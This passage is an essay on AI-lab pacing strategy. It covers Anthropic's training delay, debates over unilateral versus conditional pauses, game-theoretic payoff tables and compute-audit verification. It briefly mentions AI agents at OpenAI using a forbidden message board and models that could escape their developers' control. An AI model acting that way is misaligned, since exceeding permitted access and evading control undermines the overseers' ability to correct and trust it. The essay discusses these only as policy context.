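A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. If even the best safety practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the extra influence does not justify the extra speed. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for staying ahead, since a lab that fell to second place because of a long delay would keep some of its influence.

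The embedded evaluators are a recent example in Amodei's favour. Anthropic committed to them in September, and later that month the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the industry. But the attack on Hugging Face had already given everyone a separate reason to want outsiders in the labs. A rival adopting its own waiting period would be better evidence, because Anthropic's waiting period did not follow from any particular incident.

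The argument about authoritarian states depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would leave most of that lead intact. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan answers the fear that China would overtake a country that paused, but it requires government action and does not show that one company could safely do the same.

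### Who should set the pace, and who benefits

Dave Karpf objects that a company should not set its own pace. Anthropic chose the length of its delay, the standard that would end it and the exceptions to its waiting period. Amodei's answer is a proposed law that would let an agency lengthen the wait and let the government block a training run. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

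Until such a law exists, a lab has to choose a pace, and going slower gives the public more time to decide. Karpf's objection is therefore a good reason not to let Anthropic judge whether it has slowed down enough, but it gives the company little reason to go faster.

Critics can also say that a general slowdown benefits the leading company. If all labs slowed equally, their ranking would tend to stay the same, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But some of his proposals would be costly for Anthropic. He opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and does not want compliance with AI law to protect them from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted convenient regulation would probably ask for that protection. When Anthropic delays alone, it also gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

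Häggström's complaint is harder to answer. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but, without a guarantee that competitors will do the same, has adopted only 14. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei could reply that Anthropic would lose its place at the front if it waited longer. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days gives this some support, because the gap between leading American labs is about that long. But the same model estimates that a 14-day wait sets a lab back 37 days, so Anthropic could probably wait longer than it does and still remain close to its rivals.

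The timing of Anthropic's record share offering has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for a joint pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. The June warning may have helped to advertise the company, and by 30 November news of a delay could no longer reduce what the offering raised. The news could still lower the share price, which would hurt Anthropic's owners and any staff who hold shares.

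Amodei wrote only that Anthropic decided on the delay "recently", so it is unclear whether the decision came before the offering. If it did, and the company told investors, Anthropic risked raising less money for the sake of safety. A later decision would be weaker evidence against the charge of self-interest.

Some people wondered whether the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception. Anthropic's computing schedules could settle the question by showing whether it had reserved chips for a November run and then used them for something else. An embedded evaluator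 could check those records and publish the answer without revealing how the model works.

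## The dispute over stopping alone and raising the alarm

Some people who found Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate want careful labs to stop outright. A month before the company announced the wait, Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) argued that it would be a mistake for careful labs to stop on their own, even if AI could kill everyone. Alexander supports a worldwide pause, but he rejects the view that a careful lab and everyone who works there should stop immediately, whatever the rest of the industry does.

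### Alexander's case

SURA applies to companies, employees and countries. A company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Employees who share that concern should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that understands the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others, such as China, to continue. Alexander describes SURA as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving objected that this description ignores pauses that end if rivals do not follow.

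Alexander prefers to work on two plans at once, both adapted from a longer list by the AI Futures Project. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, in which people could solve alignment, find ways to enhance human intelligence or make the pause permanent. If the world cannot agree on a global pause, then under Plan C the labs that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their shared lead over the next lab allows. They would spend that time on alignment, then release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before the others catch up. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if a global pause does not come in time.

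The two plans need different preparation. Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies that are far ahead, have strong alignment teams and will use their lead when the time comes. Until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alerted the public, people in AI safety put more effort into Plan A, which Alexander thinks was right. But he objects that some of them now treat Plan C as discredited and would give up its chances of success to improve Plan A's only slightly or not at all.

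According to Mowshowitz, who summarised the essay before criticising it, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and that people then survive with 90% probability. If it fails, they survive with 50% probability when careful labs lead the race and 30% when those labs have quit. The overall chance of survival is 54% if the careful labs stay. If they quit, the chance of Plan A has to rise from 10% to 40% to keep the overall chance at 54%.

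The answer changes if Plan C is nearly hopeless. Suppose people have only a 10% chance of surviving it when careful labs lead and a 5% chance when they don't. To be worthwhile, a stop then has to raise the chance of Plan A only from 10% to about 15%. This is why Alexander says, in Mowshowitz's summary, that SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is close to impossible, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that public resignations help win a pause. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete, and that SURA could still be right even if all four were false.

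Alexander also thinks SURA would reduce the chance of Plan A. One possible reason is that a successful company has more influence over governments. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the LessWrong writer CA23 counts this among the best arguments for Anthropic's approach. Events in the autumn of 2026 modestly support it. The leaders of the most successful labs asked for slower development, and the US government responded with voluntary commitments, though not with a slowdown. But people may ask why a lab that warns of extinction continues to build, and they would find a lab that gave up billions of dollars easier to believe. No frontier lab has stopped for good, so nobody knows how a government would react.

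### Saving a lead for the dangerous point

In 2023, before Plan C had its name, people debating a pause called the idea behind it a "surgical pause". A lab can use up its lead only once, so it should pause when safety research is most valuable. That is probably in the last months before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

Suppose a careful lab is four months ahead of a careless one and both advance at the same steady rate. The careful lab expects to reach the danger point, beyond which its models could escape control, in month 12, and the careless lab would reach it in month 16. The table shows what happens if the careful lab pauses for four months starting now, starting in month 12, or starting in month 12 after misjudging the danger point by two months.

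| Careful lab stops | Danger point, if it never stopped | What it studies during the stop | First dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 12, as expected | Today's models | Month 16 |
| Month 12 | Month 12, as expected | Models just short of dangerous | Month 16 |
| Month 12 | Month 10, earlier than expected | Models that are already dangerous | Month 10 |
| Month 12 | Month 14, later than expected | Models two months short of dangerous | Month 18 |

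If the lab judges the danger point correctly, saving the lead is clearly better. The first dangerous model arrives in month 16 either way, but the lab has spent four months studying much more informative systems. If the danger comes two months earlier than expected, the lab works with a dangerous model for two months without realising it. If it is still in control when it stops, it has only two months before the careless lab's models become dangerous too. If the danger comes two months later than expected, the lab uses up its lead too soon and approaches the danger point with no advantage over the careless lab.

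Stopping now depends less on judging the danger point correctly. It delays the first dangerous model by four months wherever that point turns out to be, whereas a lab that saves its lead for later and stops too late gets no delay. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% if the lab uses its lead now, 20% if it uses it just before the danger point, and 60% if it stops too late. Saving the lead is then better only if the chance of stopping too late is below 25%.

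A two-month error is small by the standards of AI forecasting. At the pace Anthropic has reported, two months of progress lets a model complete tasks that are about 41% longer, so the lab would have to know the dangerous level of ability more precisely than that. Häggström compares the labs' situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h without knowing where the edge is. He thinks slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and the driver has to stop. The summer's events support his doubts about whether labs can recognize danger in time, since OpenAI's staff saw agents using a forbidden message board in May but did not realize how much it mattered until after the attack on Hugging Face.

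Plan C also depends on labs stopping when they would have the most to lose. At the danger point, a lab would own the most valuable product ever made, with a rival four months behind. Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances if it has a clear lead. It had made a firmer pledge to halt, but withdrew it before it could constrain the company. If several labs tried to stop together, as Alexander hopes, their agreement would resemble the pausing contract that Felstead thinks courts are most likely to find illegal.

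CA23 believes, based on Anthropic's conduct, that the company is already following a version of this strategy. In CA23's account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use its lead to work on alignment before gambling on a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a single decisive step, such as one that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic has not described its plans this way. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, but lists the lack of a clearly better plan among the arguments in its favour.

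### What one more stop does to Plan C

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan A may well fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that Plan C would suffer if every careful lab and researcher followed SURA to the letter. But each individual or company decides only about its own work, and Mowshowitz thinks it is unclear whether one more stop or resignation hurts Plan C. He expects the reasonable versions to help.

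His reason is that most of these efforts serve both plans. Politicians who understand the danger are more likely to negotiate a global pause, and they could also give labs legal permission for a shorter one. A worried public makes it harder for a lab to break its promise to spend its lead. In the first invented example, if one lab's partial stop lowered the chance of surviving Plan C from 50% to 48%, the stop would only have to raise the chance of Plan A from 10% to about 14% to make up for that loss.

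This argument works better for an employee than for a company. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so one resignation hardly changes its position. But there are only a few frontier labs, and if just one or two are careful enough for Plan C, losing one could end the plan. Alexander's warning is therefore much more convincing against a permanent stop by the most careful lab than against resignations or short delays.

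*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) gives some reason to think the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Herd and cousin_it debated whether money and effort should go to alignment or to slowing AI down, exchanging private drafts until neither wanted to revise further. Each persuaded the other on many points, and their positions converged a lot. But this was only one exchange between two people, and they chose a method that encourages agreement.

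Mowshowitz also argues that capability work uses up the time left before AI becomes dangerous. In the worked example, suppose the careful lab works harder and will reach the danger point in month 10 instead of month 12. Its lead grows from four months to six, but everyone still has only 16 months before the careless lab arrives. The careful lab has two fewer months to prepare with weaker models and two more with stronger ones. If its discoveries also help the careless lab arrive in month 15, everyone has one month less. A lab therefore cannot count its lead as extra time, because it creates the lead by reaching the danger point sooner.

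In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economist Nicholas Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He argues that a lab needs a lead and some market power before it can add extra monitoring or delay when something looks risky. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then choose riskier strategies. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the link between a lead and caution, though it also shows that a leader's exit sometimes makes the race safer.

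Decker thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. That estimate makes stopping today look premature, but it also makes it doubtful that a lab could save its present lead. With labs only weeks or months apart, the lead could change hands many times in three years. A shorter forecast makes saving a lead more practical and leaves less time to do it. (A company called Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, which was advertising its software jobs. Decker says his views are independent.)

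### Buterin's objection and Alexander's answer

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacked the morality of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He writes as a long-time admirer of Alexander and says he has only medium confidence in his views. He thinks Plan C is quite different in tone from the openly domineering version of the AI race that some American technologists favour, but is almost the same plan. Both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should build it before the bad ones do.

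Buterin's test is whether the world would be better if everybody behaved this way. He takes it partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. Logical argument is the first kind, because in good conditions the side with the better evidence has an advantage, and violence is the second. Racing to build AI is like violence because computing power and talented engineers help a reckless lab as much as a careful one. If every lab believes in its own goodness, then under Plan C all of them should speed up.

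The history of the industry supports him. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what Google would do with advanced AI. Some of OpenAI's staff thought it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had also fallen out with it, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. These founders had reasons for their distrust, and some of them may have been right, but each attempt to build AI more responsibly also added a competitor.

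Buterin goes too far in treating the two plans as functionally the same. Unlike a plan simply to win the race, Plan C includes a stop at the most dangerous moment. The difference is real if labs keep their promise to stop. Until that moment, however, an outsider would see the same behaviour from a lab that meant to stop and one that did not.

Buterin would rather build a larger coalition. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that Plan C could create mistrust even among safety-minded labs. He proposed strengthening defences throughout society, dividing model weights among several holders, and widening access to open-weight AI, which anyone can download and run. These proposals address the concentration of power better than Plan C does. But open weights would help careless developers catch up, and nobody can recall a model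 after releasing it.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length Alexander's reply on X, where he says he too wants a bargain in which everyone gains. He would most like governments and labs to agree on a mutual pause. Failing that, he would like the careful labs to arrange one among themselves. He accepts that these efforts might fail, but denies that people who try and fail to strike a bargain should then press the better side to surrender.

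He gave several comparisons. He thinks both American political parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to withdraw halfway through an election. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but he would not want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter, but he stays on it so that bad people do not dominate it.

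Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out what makes joining the AI race objectionable. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a country secretly collects enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power, and another country does the same to get there first. Pace also imagines a company that works on AI safety and then starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

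Pace identifies a weakness in Alexander's comparisons. A careful lab's superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people it was meant to protect, whereas a Democratic victory does not risk ending elections everywhere and Ukraine's army does not endanger humanity by defending Ukraine. Nuclear weapons are the closest match, but a country keeps them mainly to deter an attack, and a lab that builds dangerous AI does not deter its rival from building it too.

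But Pace's examples about Mexico and nuclear weapons assume a government strong enough to defeat both sides, while Alexander proposed Plan C for a world in which nobody has managed to stop the race. The doomsday company is a fairer challenge, and whether to join it depends on how much safer it is than its competitor. Pace says "slightly", which makes joining look absurd. If the company's device were a hundred times less likely to go off and would prevent the competitor from finishing its own, many people would hesitate to call joining absurd.

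Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the labs who posts as So8res, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes responsibility for building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He does not claim to know what is right in those circumstances. Alexander should be able to accept this argument, since his own strategy is to work as hard as possible for Plan A while preparing Plan C. Outsiders can also use it to judge a lab that stays in the race, by looking at how much the lab spends on making a joint pause possible and whether it supports laws that would stop its own training too.

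### How far behind the other labs are

The size of a lab's lead depends on which rivals count as careless. If only Anthropic is careful enough for Plan C, its lead is the gap between it and OpenAI or Google. If all three are careful enough, their shared lead is the gap between them and the fourth-place lab, and that gap could be several months longer.

CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it needs one. Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both estimates are consistent with the releases of autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within days of each other. Which lab leads can also depend on the task. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and thought it very intelligent, but kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes because Astra had become less useful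 in other ways.

Public releases are imperfect evidence, because labs may have much stronger models that they have not released, as OpenAI did when it launched Astra in September. Still, a lab that does not know its rivals' unreleased models cannot be confident that it has a four-month lead to use. If the gap is less than a month, Plan C by itself does very little for Anthropic, and Anthropic would lose correspondingly little by stopping early. Its best chance of a useful lead would then come from a joint pause with its closest rivals.

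### How much followers depend on the leader

A lead lasts longer if the followers advance by copying the leader. They can read its papers, hire its staff or learn from its products that something is possible. They can also distill its models, which means training their own models on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint, and Buterin says he has trouble taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously. But the companies probably wouldn't have paid for so many exchanges if they had learned little from them.

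DeepSeek also provides evidence that a lab can copy a rival without much access to its work. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning. A little over four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so R1 was not clearly an independent achievement, but either way, keeping the method secret did not preserve OpenAI's lead for long.

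If the leader stopped, such followers would slow down only after they had caught up with its released models. Suppose the careful lab in the earlier example stops with a four-month lead, half of which is unreleased work. The careless lab reaches the last released model in two months at its usual speed. If half of that speed came from copying, the remaining two months of work take it four months, so the lead lasts six months instead of four. A lab can therefore make its lead last longer by keeping its most advanced models private, but this makes them harder for outsiders to examine.

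The other leading American labs probably depend less on the leader than DeepSeek did. They have their own large research teams and, increasingly, their own AI systems to speed up the work. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, and a rival with a model almost as good can get much of the same help. The hope that everyone would slow down if the leader stopped was more plausible a few years ago, when one lab often had to show the others that a method worked.

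### Whether Chinese developers would take the lead

If one American lab stopped, China would not take the lead. Without Anthropic, for example, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of any Chinese developer. Only SURA's demand that a whole country stop creates this danger. A company that cites China as its reason for not stopping therefore has to explain why its American rivals would not stay ahead.

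If all the American labs stopped, Chinese developers would be the ones catching up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which falls within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also assumed in December that American companies' closed models have a large capability lead. These figures describe released models, and the gap in ability could now be larger because the leading American labs have sped up. With a seven-month gap, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months if they kept their pace, and perhaps in a year or more if they depended heavily on American models.

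An American pause of a few months probably would not give China the lead, but the decades-long pause in Plan A would unless China joined it. Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. His plan has a fallback if China keeps racing, which includes looking for ways to slow China down, while SURA, as Alexander defines it, has no fallback. Nobody has evidence yet on how China would respond to a real American pause, since its government has had only speeches and essays to react to.

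### Whether careful staff should quit or stay

Mowshowitz says that public resignations from major labs "obviously" work, and they do at least attract attention. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, newspapers around the world reported it. After Coxon's resignation, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and said that Anthropic was not Coxon's main concern, which Coxon quickly denied.

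A resignation can also change a company's conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the plans that Alexander adapted. Alexander also helped write the project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, so his own work owes something to a man who quit and raised the alarm.

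None of these resignations visibly slowed a lab. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon left, but he gave other reasons for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training. Departures can speed up the race, as they did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

The main argument for staying is that a lab needs people who will object. In a 2024 discussion on akash's forum page, one person wanted to steer lab employees who doubted their impact towards work with governments. Another worried about "evaporative cooling", in which the most concerned people leave first and the lab is left with almost nobody serious about safety. This worry applies mainly to safety staff, because a lab that loses an alignment researcher may continue at the same speed with less protection, whereas one that loses a capability researcher slows a little and may find a replacement.

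Some people answer that labs use their alignment researchers to justify building dangerous systems, so the labs would lose this excuse if those researchers left en masse. They might not lose it, because much of a model's later training is about getting it to do what users want. A company could present the people who do this work as its alignment team, and few politicians would notice the difference.

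Staff who stay can have a lot of power if they act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. Staff could use the same threat to demand a slowdown. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, much as the standard reply would predict.

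Evidence that careful staff have made a lab safe enough is harder to find. CA23 thinks that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Whether that justifies staying depends on how hard alignment is. A careful researcher at Anthropic may prevent a disaster if good engineering and sincere concern are enough, but mostly helps the company look responsible if it doesn't know how to solve the problem.

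The case for quitting is therefore stronger for capability researchers than for alignment researchers, and SURA is too blunt in asking both to leave. An alignment researcher who stays should still know what would make them quit. A group of them could publish the conditions under which they would resign together, for example if their lab trained its next model after failing its own control tests. The lab would keep their help in the meantime, but it would have to consider losing all of them at once before it started training.

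## A pause that ends if rivals do not follow

Alexander argued against a stop that continues whatever the other labs do. Three days later, on 3 November 2026, Irving replied with a plan for a conditional pause. Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Under his plan, one frontier lab would halt its capability research without waiting for an agreement, and would start training again if its rivals carried on.

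Irving thinks Alexander attacked a straw man. Alexander has made the same complaint about opponents of joint pauses. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter explains that both China and the United States would slow their training, but the opponent keeps attacking "unilateral pauses".

### What the lab would do

The lab, which Irving imagines as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped capability research. The pause could cover only frontier training runs, or it could also cover small-scale research aimed at making models more capable. Small experiments produce the methods that large runs later use, so a rival would have little reason to pause in response if the lab stopped only the large runs.

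The lab decides for itself what counts as capability research. A joint pause would need one definition to fit companies with different teams and training methods. A single lab can name the teams and projects that will stop, which disrupts its other work less. The danger is that it will choose a definition under which hardly anything stops, so Irving's lab would also say that it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and adapt it to their work.

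Irving's lab would keep its capability researchers and move them to alignment and product work. Product work would bring in revenue from existing models, and keeping the staff together would let the lab resume capability work. Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development needs progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. Irving's lab would hold capabilities back and assign some of its capability researchers to safety.

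*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines a more dramatic announcement, in which Anthropic stops capabilities work for three months, puts everything into safety and lets outsiders verify this. Anthropic declares that there is now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and asks the other labs to stop too and join the safety work. The post predicts enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, but calls the scenario highly speculative.

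In Irving's plan, training resumes if the pause does not cause others to pause. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run instead ends when Anthropic judges its own safeguards good enough, whatever its rivals are doing.

### What this does to Alexander's objections

Alexander's main complaint about SURA was that it has no plan for what happens if the race continues. In that case, Irving's lab would rejoin the race, and it would still have most of what it needs for Plan C. If a lab with a four-month lead stops completely for six weeks and persuades no rival to follow, it still has a lead of about two and a half months, and its alignment research is further along.

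The pause also gives the lab practice at stopping. Plan C depends on a lab halting when its product is most valuable, and a company that has never halted its research may not know how. The pause passes Buterin's test in *Contra Scott on SURA* as well, because the race would end if every lab stopped on these terms.

The plan works less well for a lab with a very small lead. If Anthropic is less than a month ahead, as CA23 predicts it will be when the lead matters, a failed six-week trial could put it in second place. But a lead that short is worth little under Plan C anyway.

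Irving also disputes Alexander's view of the game theory, saying that a promise to stop if others stop is "not strictly easier" to get from a company than an actual stop. The promise looks easier because the company doesn't have to act until the others stop. But to keep it, the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will react to its own choice, and companies don't tend to act on evidence of that kind.

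Events in 2026 support him. Anthropic's June offer to join a verified pause has not stopped any training, while OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted training because of problems or weaknesses in their own systems. But the same point counts against the plan, because a rival deciding whether to follow also has to reason about what other companies will do. If companies rarely act on such reasoning, few will follow on that basis. A lab that wants rivals to join its pause should therefore publish the evidence of danger that made it stop, so that they can check it against their own models.

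### Working the game

Suppose a lab and one rival each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs to the lab, which are invented, are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 4 | 1 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which is true only if p is above 1/2.

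Suppose the race has ten periods left and the lab pauses for only one of them, as a trial. If the rival ignores the pause, the lab gets 1 in that period and 2 in each of the other nine, an average of 1.9. Replacing 1 with 1.9 lowers the threshold to about 9%.

Both calculations assume that the rival is equally likely to pause whether or not the lab does. If the rival would pause only after the lab did, a lab that races is certain to get 2, and the thresholds are even lower.

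| Payoff for pausing alone | Rival decides independently | Rival pauses only in response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (long pause) | 50% | 33% |
| 1.9 (short trial) | 9% | 5% |

A shorter trial gives the rival less time to respond. A board that needs a month to decide will not match a two-week pause. Shortening the trial can therefore reduce the chance that the rival follows by more than it reduces the chance needed to justify the pause.

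Now suppose the payoff for racing while the rival pauses is 5 instead of 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round with independent choices, the expected payoff is 2 + 3p for racing and 1 + 3p for pausing, so racing is better for every value of p. The short trial also fails in this game.

The case for pausing must then depend on what happens in later rounds, or on pressure from governments, customers or staff. Irving's condition for resuming makes later rounds matter. If the lab stopped for good, a rival that raced on would get 5 in every period, more than the 4 it would get by pausing. If the lab will resume after one period, the rival gets 5 once and then 2 in each of the next nine periods, an average of 2.3. It does much better by pausing too, though it may wait until the last day of the trial.

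The same threat can sustain a joint pause. A lab that secretly trains while the other pauses gets a payoff of 5 until the other finds out and resumes, and 2 afterwards. Cheating beats the payoff of 4 from honestly pausing only if it stays hidden for more than two-thirds of the remaining race.

These calculations assume that no single period decides the outcome. If AI research speeds up so much that a few months' lead becomes unbeatable, a rival can take the lead during the pause and ignore the threat to resume. A conditional pause is therefore more likely to work if it starts long before the danger point, but Alexander wants labs to save their lead until they reach that point.

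### Which game the labs are in

Altman and Hassabis have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop", according to the post imagining an Anthropic pause. A lab in a stag hunt would say this, but so would a lab in a prisoner's dilemma, because it too gains when others stop.

Better evidence would come from a lab that knew its rival had stopped and had to choose whether to continue. Events in the summer of 2026 did not provide that evidence, because OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, three days before Anthropic revealed that it had been pausing some of its own training.

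Lab leaders who believe their own warnings are probably in a stag hunt, since they would be better off if everyone called off the race than if they won a race that may kill them. Their companies may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A shareholder who owns only Anthropic stock gains a lot if Anthropic races while OpenAI pauses, and may not believe in the danger. An investor with stakes in several labs cares less about which one wins. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while competing with it.

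Lab staff have mixed incentives. Many own shares in their employer, but they can move to another lab if it falls behind, and they face the same danger as everyone else. In July, more than a thousand of them asked the government for the means to slow down together, which suggests that many would prefer a joint pause to winning the race.

Most of the public has no stake in whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first. If the two are equally careful and each adds its own risk, the public's payoff might be 4 if both pause, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. One lab's pause then adds 1 to the public's payoff whatever the other lab does, so it benefits the public even if the other lab is certain not to follow. A lone pause would hurt the public only if the lab that keeps going is so much more careless that its lead makes everyone worse off than a race between the two would. The standard reply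 assumes this.

Countries face the same choice about who goes first. Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too, and that the chances of this are "very low" but "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Instead of this conditional promise, Lifland proposes a conditional pause in which the United States would go first, so that China could see the pause before deciding.

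### Checking that a lab has stopped

In the 2023 debate over *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant wrote that a single company's halt is "not credible without assurances" and would favour the least responsible developers. The point about credibility is right, because a rival cannot respond to a pause it doesn't believe is real.

A group at Berkeley led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday has proposed a very thorough way for governments to check that rivals are pausing. Weinberg (2026) describes their report in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* The report considers leaders who would rather pause if they could be confident that others were pausing or that they would detect cheating reasonably soon. Under the proposal, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and replace them over time with chips that can only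 run approved models. The group thinks this could sustain a pause of at least ten years. Weinberg had been sceptical that anyone could get all the parties to stop.

No lab could arrange that by itself, but it could open its computing records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power and an independent auditor to verify the figures. In their sample disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on other research such as safety, and 4% on the filters that guard its models, and leaves 7% idle. During a pause, the share spent on capability research should fall to almost nothing, and an auditor could check whether it had.

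The check doesn't have to be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the race has a year left, a lab gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. An auditor who examined the records every quarter would have two chances to catch it by then. If the race has only four months left, a quarterly audit comes too late.

However, computing records would miss some capability work. Researchers can write down ideas and test them after the pause, and a lab can label an experiment as safety research when it also advances capabilities. The lab can also save its customers' conversations to train on later. Larsen and Dean's sample allows for something like this, noting that the company trains on 2% of its customer service.

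A lab could also keep using its best unreleased model to plan its next one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) examine a rule against this, which would let a lab do AI research only with models that are, say, six months old. They rate such a lag about as highly as a cap on computing for capability research, or slightly lower. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits. Irving's lab could adopt both throughout its pause, and an auditor could check the lag against records of which models its researchers had used.

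### Investors and departing staff

Some people fear that a lab, or the whole industry, could not restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment, and that the investment depends on momentum. The author thinks investors scare easily, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of declining investment and interest. wolajacy considers that a disaster because never building superintelligence would, in the author's view, be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

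Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long stop is low. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it.

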